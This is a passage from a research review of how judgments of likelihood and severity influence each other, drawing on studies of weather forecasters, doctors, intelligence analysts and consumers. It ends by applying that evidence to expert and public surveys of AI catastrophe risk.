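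Liefgreen and colleagues tentatively suggest that language explains the difference, because participants in those two countries read the survey in English and the others read it in their own languages. Their pilot study counts against this. Its 113 participants in Indonesia also read the survey in Bahasa and its 37 in the Philippines also read it in English, but only those in the Philippines chose a higher likelihood row when the outcome was more severe.

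Two other details may explain more. In the pilot, the Indonesian participants saw less difference between the mild impacts and the severe ones, so severity had less chance to affect their likelihood ratings. In the main study, the email inviting Filipino forecasters mistakenly included the research questions. Forecasters who know that researchers are looking for a severity effect may try not to show one.

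The pilot is also weaker evidence about professionals. Half of its Indonesian participants were 21 or younger, and the researchers recruited partly through a state college of meteorology. The main study also recruited through that college, but about three quarters of its participants in Indonesia and Vietnam said they prepared forecasts.

Liefgreen and colleagues also compared the row and column each participant ticked. Participants who ticked higher rows tended to tick higher columns in every country and in both studies. However, they chose the row and column with a single click, so anyone who drifted towards the red corner of the matrix would have raised both.

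### Whether the forecasters had good reasons

Unlike participants in most earlier experiments, the forecasters could record seriousness in a separate column, but they still chose a higher row for likelihood. Some might have chosen it to produce a red warning, since the matrix colours its cells from green to red and some changes of colour require a higher row as well as a higher column. Liefgreen and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it was not a main cause.

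A more serious limitation is that the stated probabilities did not match the rows neatly. A UK Met Office guide, which some participants may have known, counts 50–80% as medium and anything above 80% as high, so a forecaster given "70–90%" could defend either row. The researchers chose such ranges partly to make the task ambiguous. Severity may therefore have influenced only the choice between two defensible rows, and the study doesn't show that forecasters would move an impact into a row that plainly doesn't fit.

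Base rates could also explain the effect. A forecaster who uses "high" to mean "high for this kind of event" would choose a higher likelihood row for a rare, severe impact without confusing likelihood with severity. Some professionals do seem to use words this way. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, possibly because even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche seems high to them.

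The weather forecasters' answers to another task make this explanation less convincing. They estimated, as a percentage, the likelihood implied by each of eight completed warnings. If they had been reading the rows relative to base rates, they should have given lower percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same row. They gave higher percentages instead, with a partial eta squared of 35%. Liefgreen and colleagues also cite work by their group in which the effect persisted when only the consequences of a single weather event varied.

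When the forecasters read warnings, they therefore did not allow for the tendency they had shown when issuing them. Severity could then raise an estimate twice without either the issuer or the reader noticing. For example, a forecaster whose evidence supports a 40% chance of a severe flood might tick a row that normally means 50–80%, and a colleague might then read that row as 75% because the flood is severe.

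However, some of that increase might occur even when the event isn't severe. In *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024) passed probabilities along chains of five to seven groups, which took turns translating words into numbers and numbers into words. The estimates rose along the chain for severe, mild and even welcome events, perhaps because talking about an event draws attention to the possibility that it will happen. This can't explain why forecasters inferred higher probabilities from severe warnings than from minor ones, since both went through a single translation. But when an estimate passes from experts to reports to headlines, it may end up alarmingly high for reasons that have little to do with dread.

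An earlier forecast can also affect a later one. In eight scenarios, forecasters warned three days before the event of a low chance of either a minor or a severe impact. By the day before the event, every scenario had changed to a high chance of a "significant" impact, the second-worst category. In Indonesia and Vietnam, participants chose a higher likelihood row for this final warning if the earlier one had been of a severe impact. The difference was not statistically significant across all four countries combined (p = 0.073).

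Participants may have thought the earlier forecast was still somewhat informative. If they took the final warning to mean an impact at least as bad as the one it described, a recent forecast of something worse would be a sensible reason to think such an impact more likely. The carry-over is therefore less clearly an error than the main effect.

### Doctors

Doctors judge the probability of serious outcomes every day, and their estimates are often much too high. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues described four patients to 553 primary care practitioners in the United States, most of them doctors, for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). The table compares the practitioners' estimates before any test with the published evidence.

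| Condition | Median estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Restricted blood flow to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% |
| Urinary tract infection, in a man without pain | 20% | 0–1% |

Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest that doctors let the cost of missing a disease affect the probability they report. On this view, a doctor who is asked how likely a disease is partly answers how ready they are to treat it. In terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, the hypothesis is:

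stated odds = r × odds of disease

Here r is the harm of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one. Suppose a doctor believes the probability of pneumonia is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks missing it would be 16 times as bad as treating it needlessly. The doctor would then state odds of 16 to 4, or a probability of 80%.

Nixon and colleagues calculate from the survey that the cost ratio r would have to be 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for heart disease to explain the doctors' overestimates. They consider these values plausible, and they derive a similar figure of 14.7 for pneumonia from an older study of doctors' attitudes. But the calculation assumes that the doctors privately knew the right probabilities, so it would convert any overestimate into a cost ratio, whatever its cause. They say that their hypothesis still needs testing.

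Nixon and colleagues left out the urinary infection because they doubted the survey data were accurate, but the infection is also the worst fit for their hypothesis. A median estimate of 20% against a true probability of at most 1% implies that r is about 25 or more, which would make missing this infection relatively worse than missing breast cancer. In a worked example about another patient with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, they doubt that failing to treat is even 16 times as bad as treating needlessly.

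Poor reasoning about rare conditions could account for much of the overestimation. Morgan and colleagues also asked about a test for an unnamed disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, it would flag one who is sick and about 50 who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. The median answer was 95%, even though respondents had no particular disease to fear.

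In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 doctors gave a median estimate of 5% for the probability of cervical cancer in a case where the evidence supported 0.01%. Cervical cancer is both serious and rare, so either feature could explain the overestimate.

One study of real patients found the opposite of a severity effect. Poses and Anthony (1991), in *Availability, Wishful Thinking, and Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments for Patients with Suspected Bacteremia*, collected hospital doctors' estimates of the probability of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) for 227 patients for whom they had ordered blood cultures. The doctors overestimated the probability for most patients, but they gave lower estimates for those whom bacteremia would be most likely to kill. Poses and Anthony attribute the lower estimates to wishful thinking.

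The way patients entered the study could also explain the result. A sensible doctor tests a frail patient on weaker suspicion than a robust one, because missing an infection would be worse. So among tested patients, the frail ones will tend to have lower estimated chances of infection, even if their doctors are not being hopeful. Poses and Anthony allowed for several clinical differences between patients, but that would not necessarily remove a difference in how readily doctors ordered the test.

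Caring more about one kind of mistake doesn't always distort an estimate either. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports interviews with doctors in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The doctors regretted failing to treat a sick patient three times as much as they regretted treating a healthy one. Their estimates of deaths from tuberculosis were quite accurate, but they overestimated deaths from the treatment about eightfold. If their regret had influenced their estimates, they should have exaggerated the danger of the disease.

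### Intelligence analysts and engineers

Intelligence analysts resemble AI experts more closely than doctors do, because they can't base their forecasts on large numbers of similar cases. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit covering the Middle East and Africa. In internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

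The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average forecast was within one percentage point of how often the events occurred, so there was no sign of general exaggeration. But the forecasts covered many kinds of event, including predictions that something would not happen. Mandel and Barnes did not separate the harmful events from the harmless ones, so the average could hide an effect limited to severe outcomes.

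Each forecast was rated for its importance to policy, which is related to severity but not the same. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their estimates were too close to 50%, especially for the more important forecasts. Mandel and Barnes suspect that a professional norm of caution is the cause. When Mandel and Barnes changed 25% to 10% and 75% to 90%, the forecasts became more accurate.

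For an unlikely disaster, this kind of caution looks the same as a severity effect, because both make the estimate too high. They differ only for likely disasters, where underconfidence lowers the estimate and severity should raise it. Most estimates of AI catastrophe are well below 50%, so an inflated one could come from an expert's reluctance to give a very small number. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted a larger set of the unit's forecasts from words into numbers and also found underconfidence.

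The evidence on engineers is thinner. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009) analysed risk matrices from industry and found likelihood ratings bunched towards the middle of the scale, inflated consequence ratings and a "diagonal bias" in how people placed risks on the grid. But real risks can also line up along a diagonal, so without an independent measure of each risk, the pattern can't show that one rating influenced the other.

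### Experience and self-awareness

Among the weather forecasters, greater experience with impact-based forecasting and risk matrices did not reduce the severity effect. Both were fairly new to many participants. Liefgreen and colleagues did not measure experience in years spent forecasting, so a long career might still reduce the effect.

In other professions, experience seems to improve knowledge more than it removes bias. Mandel and Barnes found that senior intelligence analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from events that would not, but were no less underconfident. Among the doctors in the American survey, fully qualified physicians gave a median of 2% for breast cancer and those still in training gave 5%, and even the lower figure was several times too high. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, a paper on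 tumour-detection software, reports that practising radiologists and people with no medical background overestimate the probability of cancer in similar ways. None of these studies varied severity while holding everything else fixed, so they show only that professionals can share the public's errors about probability.

The forecasters also had little insight into what they were doing. Liefgreen and colleagues showed them a warning for a minor impact with a low likelihood, then asked how they would warn of a severe impact with the same likelihood. They could change only the impact column, or also raise the likelihood row. Most forecasters in every country chose to change only the column, even in Vietnam, where 79% had given severe impacts higher rows overall.

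Participants also rated how often they would use each approach in such situations. Their ratings were almost uncorrelated with how much severity had affected their own warnings (r = 0.03). This makes a deliberate strategy less likely, since people who inflate likelihoods on purpose should be able to report it. However, only 23 of 179 participants said they would always leave the row unchanged. Both measures were noisy, which weakens any correlation between them. Liefgreen and colleagues also say they did not design the materials mainly to test self-awareness.

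An expert's assurance that they have kept likelihood and severity apart is weak evidence that they have. The probability an expert states may not be the one that guides their decisions. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* found that general practitioners often misjudged the probability of a disease but still managed their patients in line with medical recommendations.

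### From weather forecasters to AI experts

There appears to be no comparable experiment on AI experts, and their task differs from the forecasters' in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

The forecasters started from a stated probability, which limited how much severity could reasonably change their estimates. Someone who reads "10–30%" and chooses the most cautious value moves from the midpoint of 20% to 30%, an increase of half. An AI expert might think the evidence on human extinction is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 10%. Moving from 1% to 10% multiplies the estimate by ten. Liefgreen and colleagues expect severity to matter more when forecasters have no defined probability to work from, as the asymmetric loss account predicts.

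AI experts also get much less feedback. A forecaster learns within days whether a flood has happened, and the Canadian analysts were mostly predicting events within about a year. An expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5% may never find out whether that was reasonable. But regular feedback did not prevent the severity effect among the forecasters, perhaps because they can't tell from a flood whether "medium" or "high" was the right row.

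The effect may be weaker in surveys because of what the estimates are for. The forecasters were choosing public warnings, and choosing too low a row could leave people unprepared. An AI expert filling in an anonymous questionnaire has less reason to think anyone's safety depends on the answer, and in Harris's experiments severity seemed to matter mainly when someone could still act on the estimate. An AI expert who gives a probability in a newspaper interview or to a parliamentary committee is much closer to the forecasters' position.

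## How probability changes judged severity

An expert who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely may also come to think it would be less bad. Researchers have studied this effect much less than the reverse, the severity effect, and mostly in consumers, students and people recruited online.

The most direct evidence comes from *Probable Cause* (2020), in which Kupor and Laurin report ten studies of how people judge the benefits and harms of products. People who learned that an outcome was more probable expected it to be larger. They also perceived it as larger when everyone had the same objective information about its size. Expecting a likelier outcome to be larger can be sensible if people haven't been told its size. But once they know the size, the probability adds no information about it, and letting it change their judgment of size conflates probability with size.

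The bias leads people to count probability twice. Suppose one skin cream gives 10% of users a rash and another gives 20% of users the same rash. The expected harm from the second cream is twice as high. Someone who also thinks the second cream's rash is a quarter worse will treat that cream as two and a half times as harmful. Kupor and Laurin point out that avoiding products that are likely to do harm is rational, but that consumers give the probability too much weight.

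Kupor and Laurin attribute the bias to people's assumption that a high probability comes from a powerful cause, and that powerful causes have large effects. For example, people who learn that a cream gives many users a rash would assume that it contains something harsh, and so expect the rash to be severe. *Cause Effect Similarity* (2016) proposes that consumers also infer large causes from large consequences. On this view, a computer crash that destroys a year's work seems to need a bigger cause than an identical crash that destroys nothing.

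If people reason in both directions, they would infer a powerful cause from a severe outcome, and a high probability from a powerful cause. This would produce a severity effect without any fear or caution. The explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for Harris's finding that people gave higher estimates when the farmer could still act.

The belief about causes should also matter less when a probability clearly doesn't depend on the strength of a cause. For example, the chance of winning a raffle depends on how many tickets the organisers sold, so a high chance is no reason to imagine a powerful cause or a big prize.

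### When a likelier harm really is worse

Inferring severity from probability is sound when one quantity determines both. Suppose a river's peak level this winter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one metre, and a flood occurs if the river rises above a wall. If μ is the expected peak relative to the top of the wall, in metres, then:

probability of a flood = Φ(μ)

average depth above the wall if it floods = μ + φ(μ) / Φ(μ)

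Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at μ, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of μ.

| Expected peak | Probability of a flood | Average depth above the wall if it floods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre below the wall | 16% | 0.53 metres |
| Level with the wall | 50% | 0.80 metres |
| 1 metre above the wall | 84% | 1.29 metres |

Someone who hears that the probability is 84% instead of 16% should expect a flood about two and a half times as deep.

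Not every hazard behaves like this. Suppose the probability that a disaster kills more than x people is (m/x)², where m is smaller than x. Doubling m makes a disaster with more than a million deaths four times as likely, but the average death toll in such disasters stays at two million. The higher probability is therefore no reason to expect a worse disaster. So whether the inference is valid depends on the shape of the distribution, which nobody knows for AI catastrophes.

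Inferring an outcome's severity from its probability is never valid when the outcome's description already specifies how bad it is. Human extinction would kill everyone whether its probability is 0.1% or 50%.

### From the chance of winning to the size of the win

People often infer too much even when the inference is valid. Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, tested this with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election. Their 1,244 online participants saw the site's forecast of either Hillary Clinton's chance of winning or her share of the vote, and estimated its forecast of the other.

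Participants who saw her chance of winning, which averaged 75%, guessed that the site was predicting she would get 60.6% of the vote, when it was actually predicting 52.5%. Those who saw her predicted share made the opposite error, guessing that her chance of winning was 59% when the site put it at 74%.

A rough calculation shows how large these errors were. If the result follows a bell curve around the predicted share, the chance of winning is Φ(lead / σ), where the lead is the predicted share minus 50 points and σ is the standard deviation. The site's two forecasts imply a σ of about 3.7 points. At that σ, a candidate predicted to get 60.6% of the vote would have a 99.8% chance of winning, not 75%. The participants' guesses would be right only if σ were about 15 points in one group and 11 or 12 in the other. They may have thought the result was much less predictable than the site's forecasts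 implied.

The calculation ignores the Electoral College, so Urminsky and colleagues also ran a test with exact answers. A jar held 99 red and green marbles, with every possible number of red ones equally likely. A statistician drew 20 marbles, returning each to the jar before drawing the next, then calculated the chance that most marbles in the jar were red and how many more red than green ones to expect. For example, 14 red draws gave a 96% chance of a red majority and an expected margin of 36 marbles. Each of the 197 participants saw one of these figures and could earn a bonus for estimating the other accurately. Those who saw the chance still overestimated the margin in all four cases.

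The format also changed how good or bad people thought the news was. Four days before the election, 226 people saw a forecast of either Clinton's chance of winning (64%) or her vote share (51.5%), and rated the forecast from "very good news" to "very bad news". Those who saw her chance of winning gave ratings further from the middle of the scale (1.75 points, against 1.38). These ratings are closer to judgments of severity, although participants were rating the forecast, not the consequences of the election.

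People similarly infer how strong a preference is from how many people share it. Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau, in *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B*, find that people who learn that 90% of consumers prefer one product assume that consumers like it far more than the alternative. Suppose each person rates both products from 1 to 10, and every pair of ratings that fits their preference is equally likely. Those who prefer A then rate it 3.67 points higher on average, and those who prefer B rate B higher by the same amount. If 90% prefer A, the average gap is 0.9 × 3.67 − 0.1 × 3.67, or about 2.9 points. If 60% do, it is only 0.7. A broader consensus implies a larger gap, but people overestimate its size.

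### Small chances and large prizes

In lotteries, people make the opposite inference. In *A new test of the risk-reward heuristic*, Skylark and Prabhu-Naik (2018) asked people to imagine a $2 lottery in which they would win by drawing a red ball from a basket of 100. Participants knew how many balls were red and guessed the prize. In both experiments, with 198 and 371 participants, people guessed larger prizes when the chance of winning was smaller.

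This is sensible, because a seller would lose money on $2 tickets that gave a high chance of a large prize. In a fair bet, the prize equals the ticket price divided by the chance of winning, so it would be $40 with five red balls and about $4.44 with 45. Participants' guesses also fell as the number of red balls rose, although they were generally too high.

People don't always assume that a probable outcome is a large one. Their inference seems to depend on how they think probability and size are related. A hazard's low probability could suggest either a severe outcome or a mild one. Someone who hears that a flood is very unlikely might picture a terrible one, because severe floods are rarer. But someone who hears that a flood is unlikely this winter might picture a shallow one, because a rising river makes a flood both more likely and deeper.

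Bad outcomes can also hurt less when people thought them more likely beforehand. *Managed Expectations Theory* (2025) reports this effect in four experiments with more than 1,000 American adults. Lowering a severity rating because an outcome is expected can therefore be correct if severity means how bad the outcome feels. It would be a mistake if severity means deaths or financial losses, since expecting a blackout does not reduce the number of deaths unless people prepare for it.

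### The affect heuristic

Judgments of likelihood and severity might also move together because both depend on how a person feels about the hazard. Psychologists call a feeling that something is good or bad "affect", and they call relying on it to answer harder questions the "affect heuristic". For example, someone who dislikes nuclear power may rate its risks as high and its benefits as low without considering either in detail.

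People usually rate riskier activities as less beneficial. Across real activities, risk and benefit should, if anything, be positively correlated, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, reasoned that people in a hurry would rely more on their feelings. They asked 54 students to rate hazards such as cars and pesticides, some with only about five seconds for each rating. The average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, though the difference was borderline significant.

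In their other experiment, just over 200 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each technology and rated both again. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the text did not discuss benefits.

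Individual answers were less consistent. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) committed to their methods in advance and repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the average change in ratings of whichever quality, risk or benefit, the text did not mention.

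| Participants read that | Other rating | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

The result held in three of the four cases. In the fourth, reading that a technology had few benefits did not make people think it was riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such information may arouse little feeling, or that people know useless technologies are rarely allowed to be dangerous.

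Efendic and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the pattern. People may simply read "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The American participants rated how beneficial each technology was "to US society as a whole", and some may have taken this to mean its benefits minus its harms. Those participants would have good reason to give a technology a higher benefit rating if it had a better safety record.

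The experiments also provide little evidence about likelihood and severity separately, because "how risky?" combines the two. They do show that information about one attribute can change a separate rating of another. Finucane and colleagues compare this to the halo effect. If the same effect applies to likelihood and severity, people who dislike a technology should rate its harms as both more likely and more severe.

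### Ignoring a probability

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* contrasts "risk as feelings", a fast and instinctive reaction to danger, with "risk as analysis", which uses logic and evidence. When feelings dominate, people may disregard probability, which Sunstein and Zeckhauser call "probability neglect". A person might know that the chance of a terrorist attack has fallen from 10% to 1%, yet support spending just as much to prevent it.

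Someone who neglects probability ignores how likely a harm is when deciding what to do about it, whereas someone who conflates probability with severity lets the likelihood distort their judgment of how bad the harm would be. The two errors can have opposite effects on decisions. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm, and its probability falls from 10% to 1%. The expected harm falls from 10 units to 1, so prevention should be worth a tenth as much. Someone who neglects probability would value it as much as before. Someone who conflates the two might now put the harm at only 50 units, which reduces the expected harm to 0.5 units, so they would value prevention a twentieth as much.

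Probability neglect is also easier to correct. If a person's estimates of likelihood and severity are sound, an analyst can multiply them and ignore the person's own choice. But multiplying them doesn't correct a severity estimate that probability has already altered.

### What this predicts for AI experts

If AI experts reason like the consumers in Kupor and Laurin's studies, those who think a catastrophe is unlikely will also tend to rate it as less bad. The affect heuristic predicts the same pattern, because experts who like AI should rate a catastrophe as both less likely and less severe. If experts instead reason as people do about lotteries, they would imagine a worse catastrophe when they think it is less likely.

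Any effect of probability on judged severity should be strongest when the outcome is vague, and weaker for outcomes like extinction that are less open to interpretation. An expert rating "a major AI accident" must first decide how major it is, and might use its probability as a clue.

No experiment appears to have varied the stated probability of a harm and asked professional risk assessors, in AI or any other field, how severe it would be. Experts may rely less than other people on probability as a clue to severity, because they know more about what causes a harm and how much damage it could do. That advantage is smaller for AI catastrophes, which no expert has observed.

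## AI surveys that ask about likelihood and impact separately

A few AI surveys ask the same people to rate both how likely a harm is and how much damage it would do. If respondents conflate the two, those who think a harm is more likely should also tend to rate it as more damaging. None of these surveys was designed to detect conflation, but their results can provide evidence for or against it.

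*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of about 120 people who had written machine learning papers and 396 registered US voters. Respondents rated 18 AI risks, ranging from misinformation and systemic bias to the collapse of civilisation, using one slider for each risk's likelihood and another for its impact.

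Respondents rated existential risks as less likely but more damaging than the other risks. Voters rated AI risks as both more likely and more damaging than the experts did.

The divergence between risks rules out a crude form of conflation, in which people set both sliders from one impression of how alarming a risk is. If they did, the risks rated highest for impact would also have been rated highest for likelihood.

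A weaker form could still be present. Suppose that unbiased respondents would lower their likelihood ratings by 8 points for every 10-point rise in impact, because worse events are usually rarer. If dread then adds 3 points for every 10-point rise, the reported likelihoods will still fall, by 5 points instead of 8. Writing b for the unbiased change in likelihood per point of impact, and c for the change that conflation adds:

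reported change in likelihood per point of impact = b + c

A negative total shows only that c is smaller than the natural decline in the true likelihood of AI harms as they get worse. Nobody knows how steep that decline is, so the survey can't put a useful limit on c.

The gap between voters and experts is also weak evidence of conflation. Even if ratings of likelihood and impact were unrelated, the group with the higher likelihood ratings would also have the higher impact ratings about half the time. Voters may have rated both higher because they expected more capable AI or favoured high numbers. Comparing individuals within each group would give stronger evidence, because it would use hundreds of pairs of ratings instead of a single difference between groups.

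### What the impact "might be"

On the same page, respondents rated the likelihood of an event and then its impact. If they reasoned like the consumers in Kupor and Laurin's studies, who thought likelier outcomes were larger, a high likelihood rating could have raised the impact rating that followed. But seeing both sliders together could also have made the ratings differ more, because respondents may have realised that the sliders measured different things, or set them differently just to avoid giving the same answer twice.

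The wording of the impact question is a bigger problem. Respondents rated what the impact on society "might be", with no instruction to assume that the event happens. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could rate how bad extinction would be and move the slider to the top, or rate how much damage to expect and choose a low number because extinction is unlikely.

An earlier survey, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), collected ratings of impact and likelihood from experts in the public and private sectors. Kilian's worksheet for respondents used clearer wording, asking about the impact "if X were to occur". However, X was a condition that might shape AI's future, such as systems staying about as capable as they were at the time, so the impact ratings don't measure the severity of a harm.

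Many respondents to the 2023 survey could have discounted impact by likelihood, even though respondents as a group rated unlikely existential risks as the most damaging. As a rough calculation, suppose everyone thinks misinformation is 80% likely and would do 40 units of damage, and that extinction is 10% likely and would do 100. Respondents who ignore likelihood when rating impact would give 40 and 100, while those who multiply damage by likelihood would give 32 and 10. Extinction would still have the higher average impact rating unless nearly three quarters of respondents multiplied.

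### Extinction as a test

The extinction scenario is useful for looking for discounting because everyone who rates it is rating the same outcome, so a low impact rating can't be explained by a respondent picturing a milder event.

Some respondents to Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey rated the impact of extinction below the maximum. Ratings of extinction's impact correlated with ratings of other catastrophic risks at 0.73 among experts and 0.66 among voters, which would be impossible if everyone had given extinction the top rating.

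Discounting could explain the low ratings. Someone who finds all catastrophic scenarios far-fetched might rate the impact of each as low, which would produce correlations like these. But someone who avoids the ends of every scale might rate every catastrophe at 80, which would also produce them.

Skipped questions may also have affected the results. The sliders started at zero, so an untouched slider could mean either "no impact" or "no answer". Gruetzemacher and colleagues replaced missing answers with estimates. If the software counted an untouched slider as missing, a respondent who thought extinction was impossible could have left the likelihood slider at zero and had that answer replaced with a higher number. Such estimates usually draw on a person's other answers, which would also strengthen the correlations between risks.

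Respondents may also disagree about values. Some people think a permanent dictatorship or vast suffering would be worse than extinction, and might save the top of the scale for those outcomes. Others might rate the impact on society by how much disruption people would live through.

The correlations also don't show how common low ratings were. If 95 out of 100 people gave every catastrophe the maximum rating and the other five gave each one 20, the ratings for any two catastrophes would be perfectly correlated, but the correlation wouldn't show that most people had given the maximum.

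A better test would compare each person's likelihood and impact ratings for extinction. If people who rated extinction less likely also rated its impact lower, neither differences in what they pictured nor a real link between likelihood and impact could easily explain the pattern. More capable AI might make extinction more likely, but extinction would kill everyone either way. The pattern could still arise because some people tend to set sliders higher than others do. A researcher could account for this by checking how high the same people set the sliders for unrelated questions.

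### Academics and the German public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 119 academics who work on AI and 1,100 members of the German public for *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025). *AI & Society* published it in 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*. Most of the academics worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge of AI.

The survey covered 71 things that AI might do within ten years, from improving our health to destroying humanity. Each person saw 15 of them, chosen at random, and rated each one on six-point scales for:

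- likelihood, from "will not happen" to "will happen"
- risk to the respondent personally
- benefit, from "useless" to "useful"
- value, meaning how positive or negative the development would be, assuming it came true

Brauner and colleagues dropped a fifth question, about risk to society, because the answers were so similar to those about personal risk. They converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

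The table shows how the ratings correlated, first across people and then across scenarios.

| Ratings | Experts, across people | Public, across people | Experts, across scenarios | Public, across scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and risk | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Likelihood and value | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

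Members of the public who thought the developments were more likely also saw slightly more risk in them. Among experts, the correlation was 0.14, which was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.32, so the experts' true correlation could easily be the same as the public's. If it were 0.21, a sample of 119 people would not produce a significant result more than a third of the time. Brauner and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that experts' expectations are independent of the risks they perceive.

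The experts' expectations were more closely tied to benefits. Those who thought AI developments were more useful also thought they were more likely, which could be wishful thinking. It could also be sound reasoning, because an expert who expects AI to become very capable has reason to expect it to do more things, and more usefully. Another possible explanation is that academics who believe in the technology are more likely to build a career on it.

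Answering quickly may have strengthened some of these correlations. The experts took a median of nine and a half minutes to complete the survey, which included 75 of these ratings, so they spent less than eight seconds on each. Time pressure may have had a similar effect on Finucane and colleagues' students. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures people's feelings about a scenario more than careful thought about its consequences.

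Averaging each person's ratings across good and bad scenarios can also hide confusion between likelihood and severity. Suppose an optimist rates the likelihood of AI improving health at 80 out of 100 and of AI escaping human control at 10. A pessimist rates them at 40 and 50, and also rates loss of control as much riskier than the optimist does. Both have an average likelihood of 45. In a survey of such people, average likelihood would be unrelated to average risk, even though everyone who thought loss of control was more likely also thought it was riskier.

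### Why "risk" is not severity

The ratings of extinction show that respondents did not treat risk as a measure of severity.

| In ten years, AI… | Experts: likelihood | Experts: risk | Experts: value | Public: likelihood | Public: risk | Public: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | 31 | −81 | −20 | 42 | −43 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 18 | −48 | 26 | 40 | −44 |
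| independently writes news | 81 | 70 | −39 | 56 | 50 | −23 |
| prevents crimes | 39 | 32 | −3 | −6 | 15 | 12 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 78 | −92 | 68 | 68 | −66 |

The experts rated 22 of the other scenarios as riskier than the destruction of humanity, including AI that prevents crimes, which they rated slightly higher. These ratings make sense if the experts took "risk" to include likelihood, but not if they were judging severity alone. Most thought AI would not destroy humanity within ten years, but they were fairly sure it would write news.

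Ratings of likelihood and risk are more closely related among the harmful scenarios. Across the 16 scenarios that the experts gave an average value of −40 or lower, the published averages for likelihood and risk have a correlation of 0.82 for the experts and 0.59 for the public. Across all 71 scenarios, this relation almost disappears because the experts rated the most beneficial developments as likely but not very risky.

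Likelihood was much less closely related to how bad people thought a harmful development would be if it happened. Across the same 16 scenarios, the correlation between likelihood and value was 0.08 for the experts and −0.17 for the public. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference for experts, because picking scenarios by their low value leaves less variation in value to explain. The averages are also imprecise, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario. Still, the results suggest that asking people to assume an event has happened removes much of the influence of likelihood from their answers.

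The value question may still not have measured severity perfectly. If everyone had taken it literally and regarded extinction as the worst possible outcome, the destruction of humanity would have scored −100. The public's average was −43, about the same as for AI making people lonely. For the average to be that high, at least 28% of the people who rated the scenario must have chosen something other than the most negative answer. Among the experts, at least about 10% must have done so.

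Some of these respondents may have been careless or not taken the scenario seriously. Thinking extinction unlikely doesn't seem to have led them to rate it as less bad, since the experts thought it much less likely than the public did but rated it as much worse. Part of that difference may be because the public gave less extreme ratings than the experts in general.

Unlike in the American survey, the German survey's experts gave higher average likelihoods than the public across all 71 scenarios (25 against 13), though they gave lower risks (19 against 35). For the 16 most harmful scenarios, the two groups' average likelihoods were almost identical (22 and 23), and both groups gave an average risk of 49. Whether the public rates AI harms higher than experts do on both questions therefore seems to depend on the survey's wording and the harms it includes, so the gap between US voters and experts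 is even weaker evidence of conflation.

Newer surveys of experts have tended to use other formats. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity instead of giving paired ratings of likelihood and impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that asked for the probabilities of defined events.

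### An experiment with headlines

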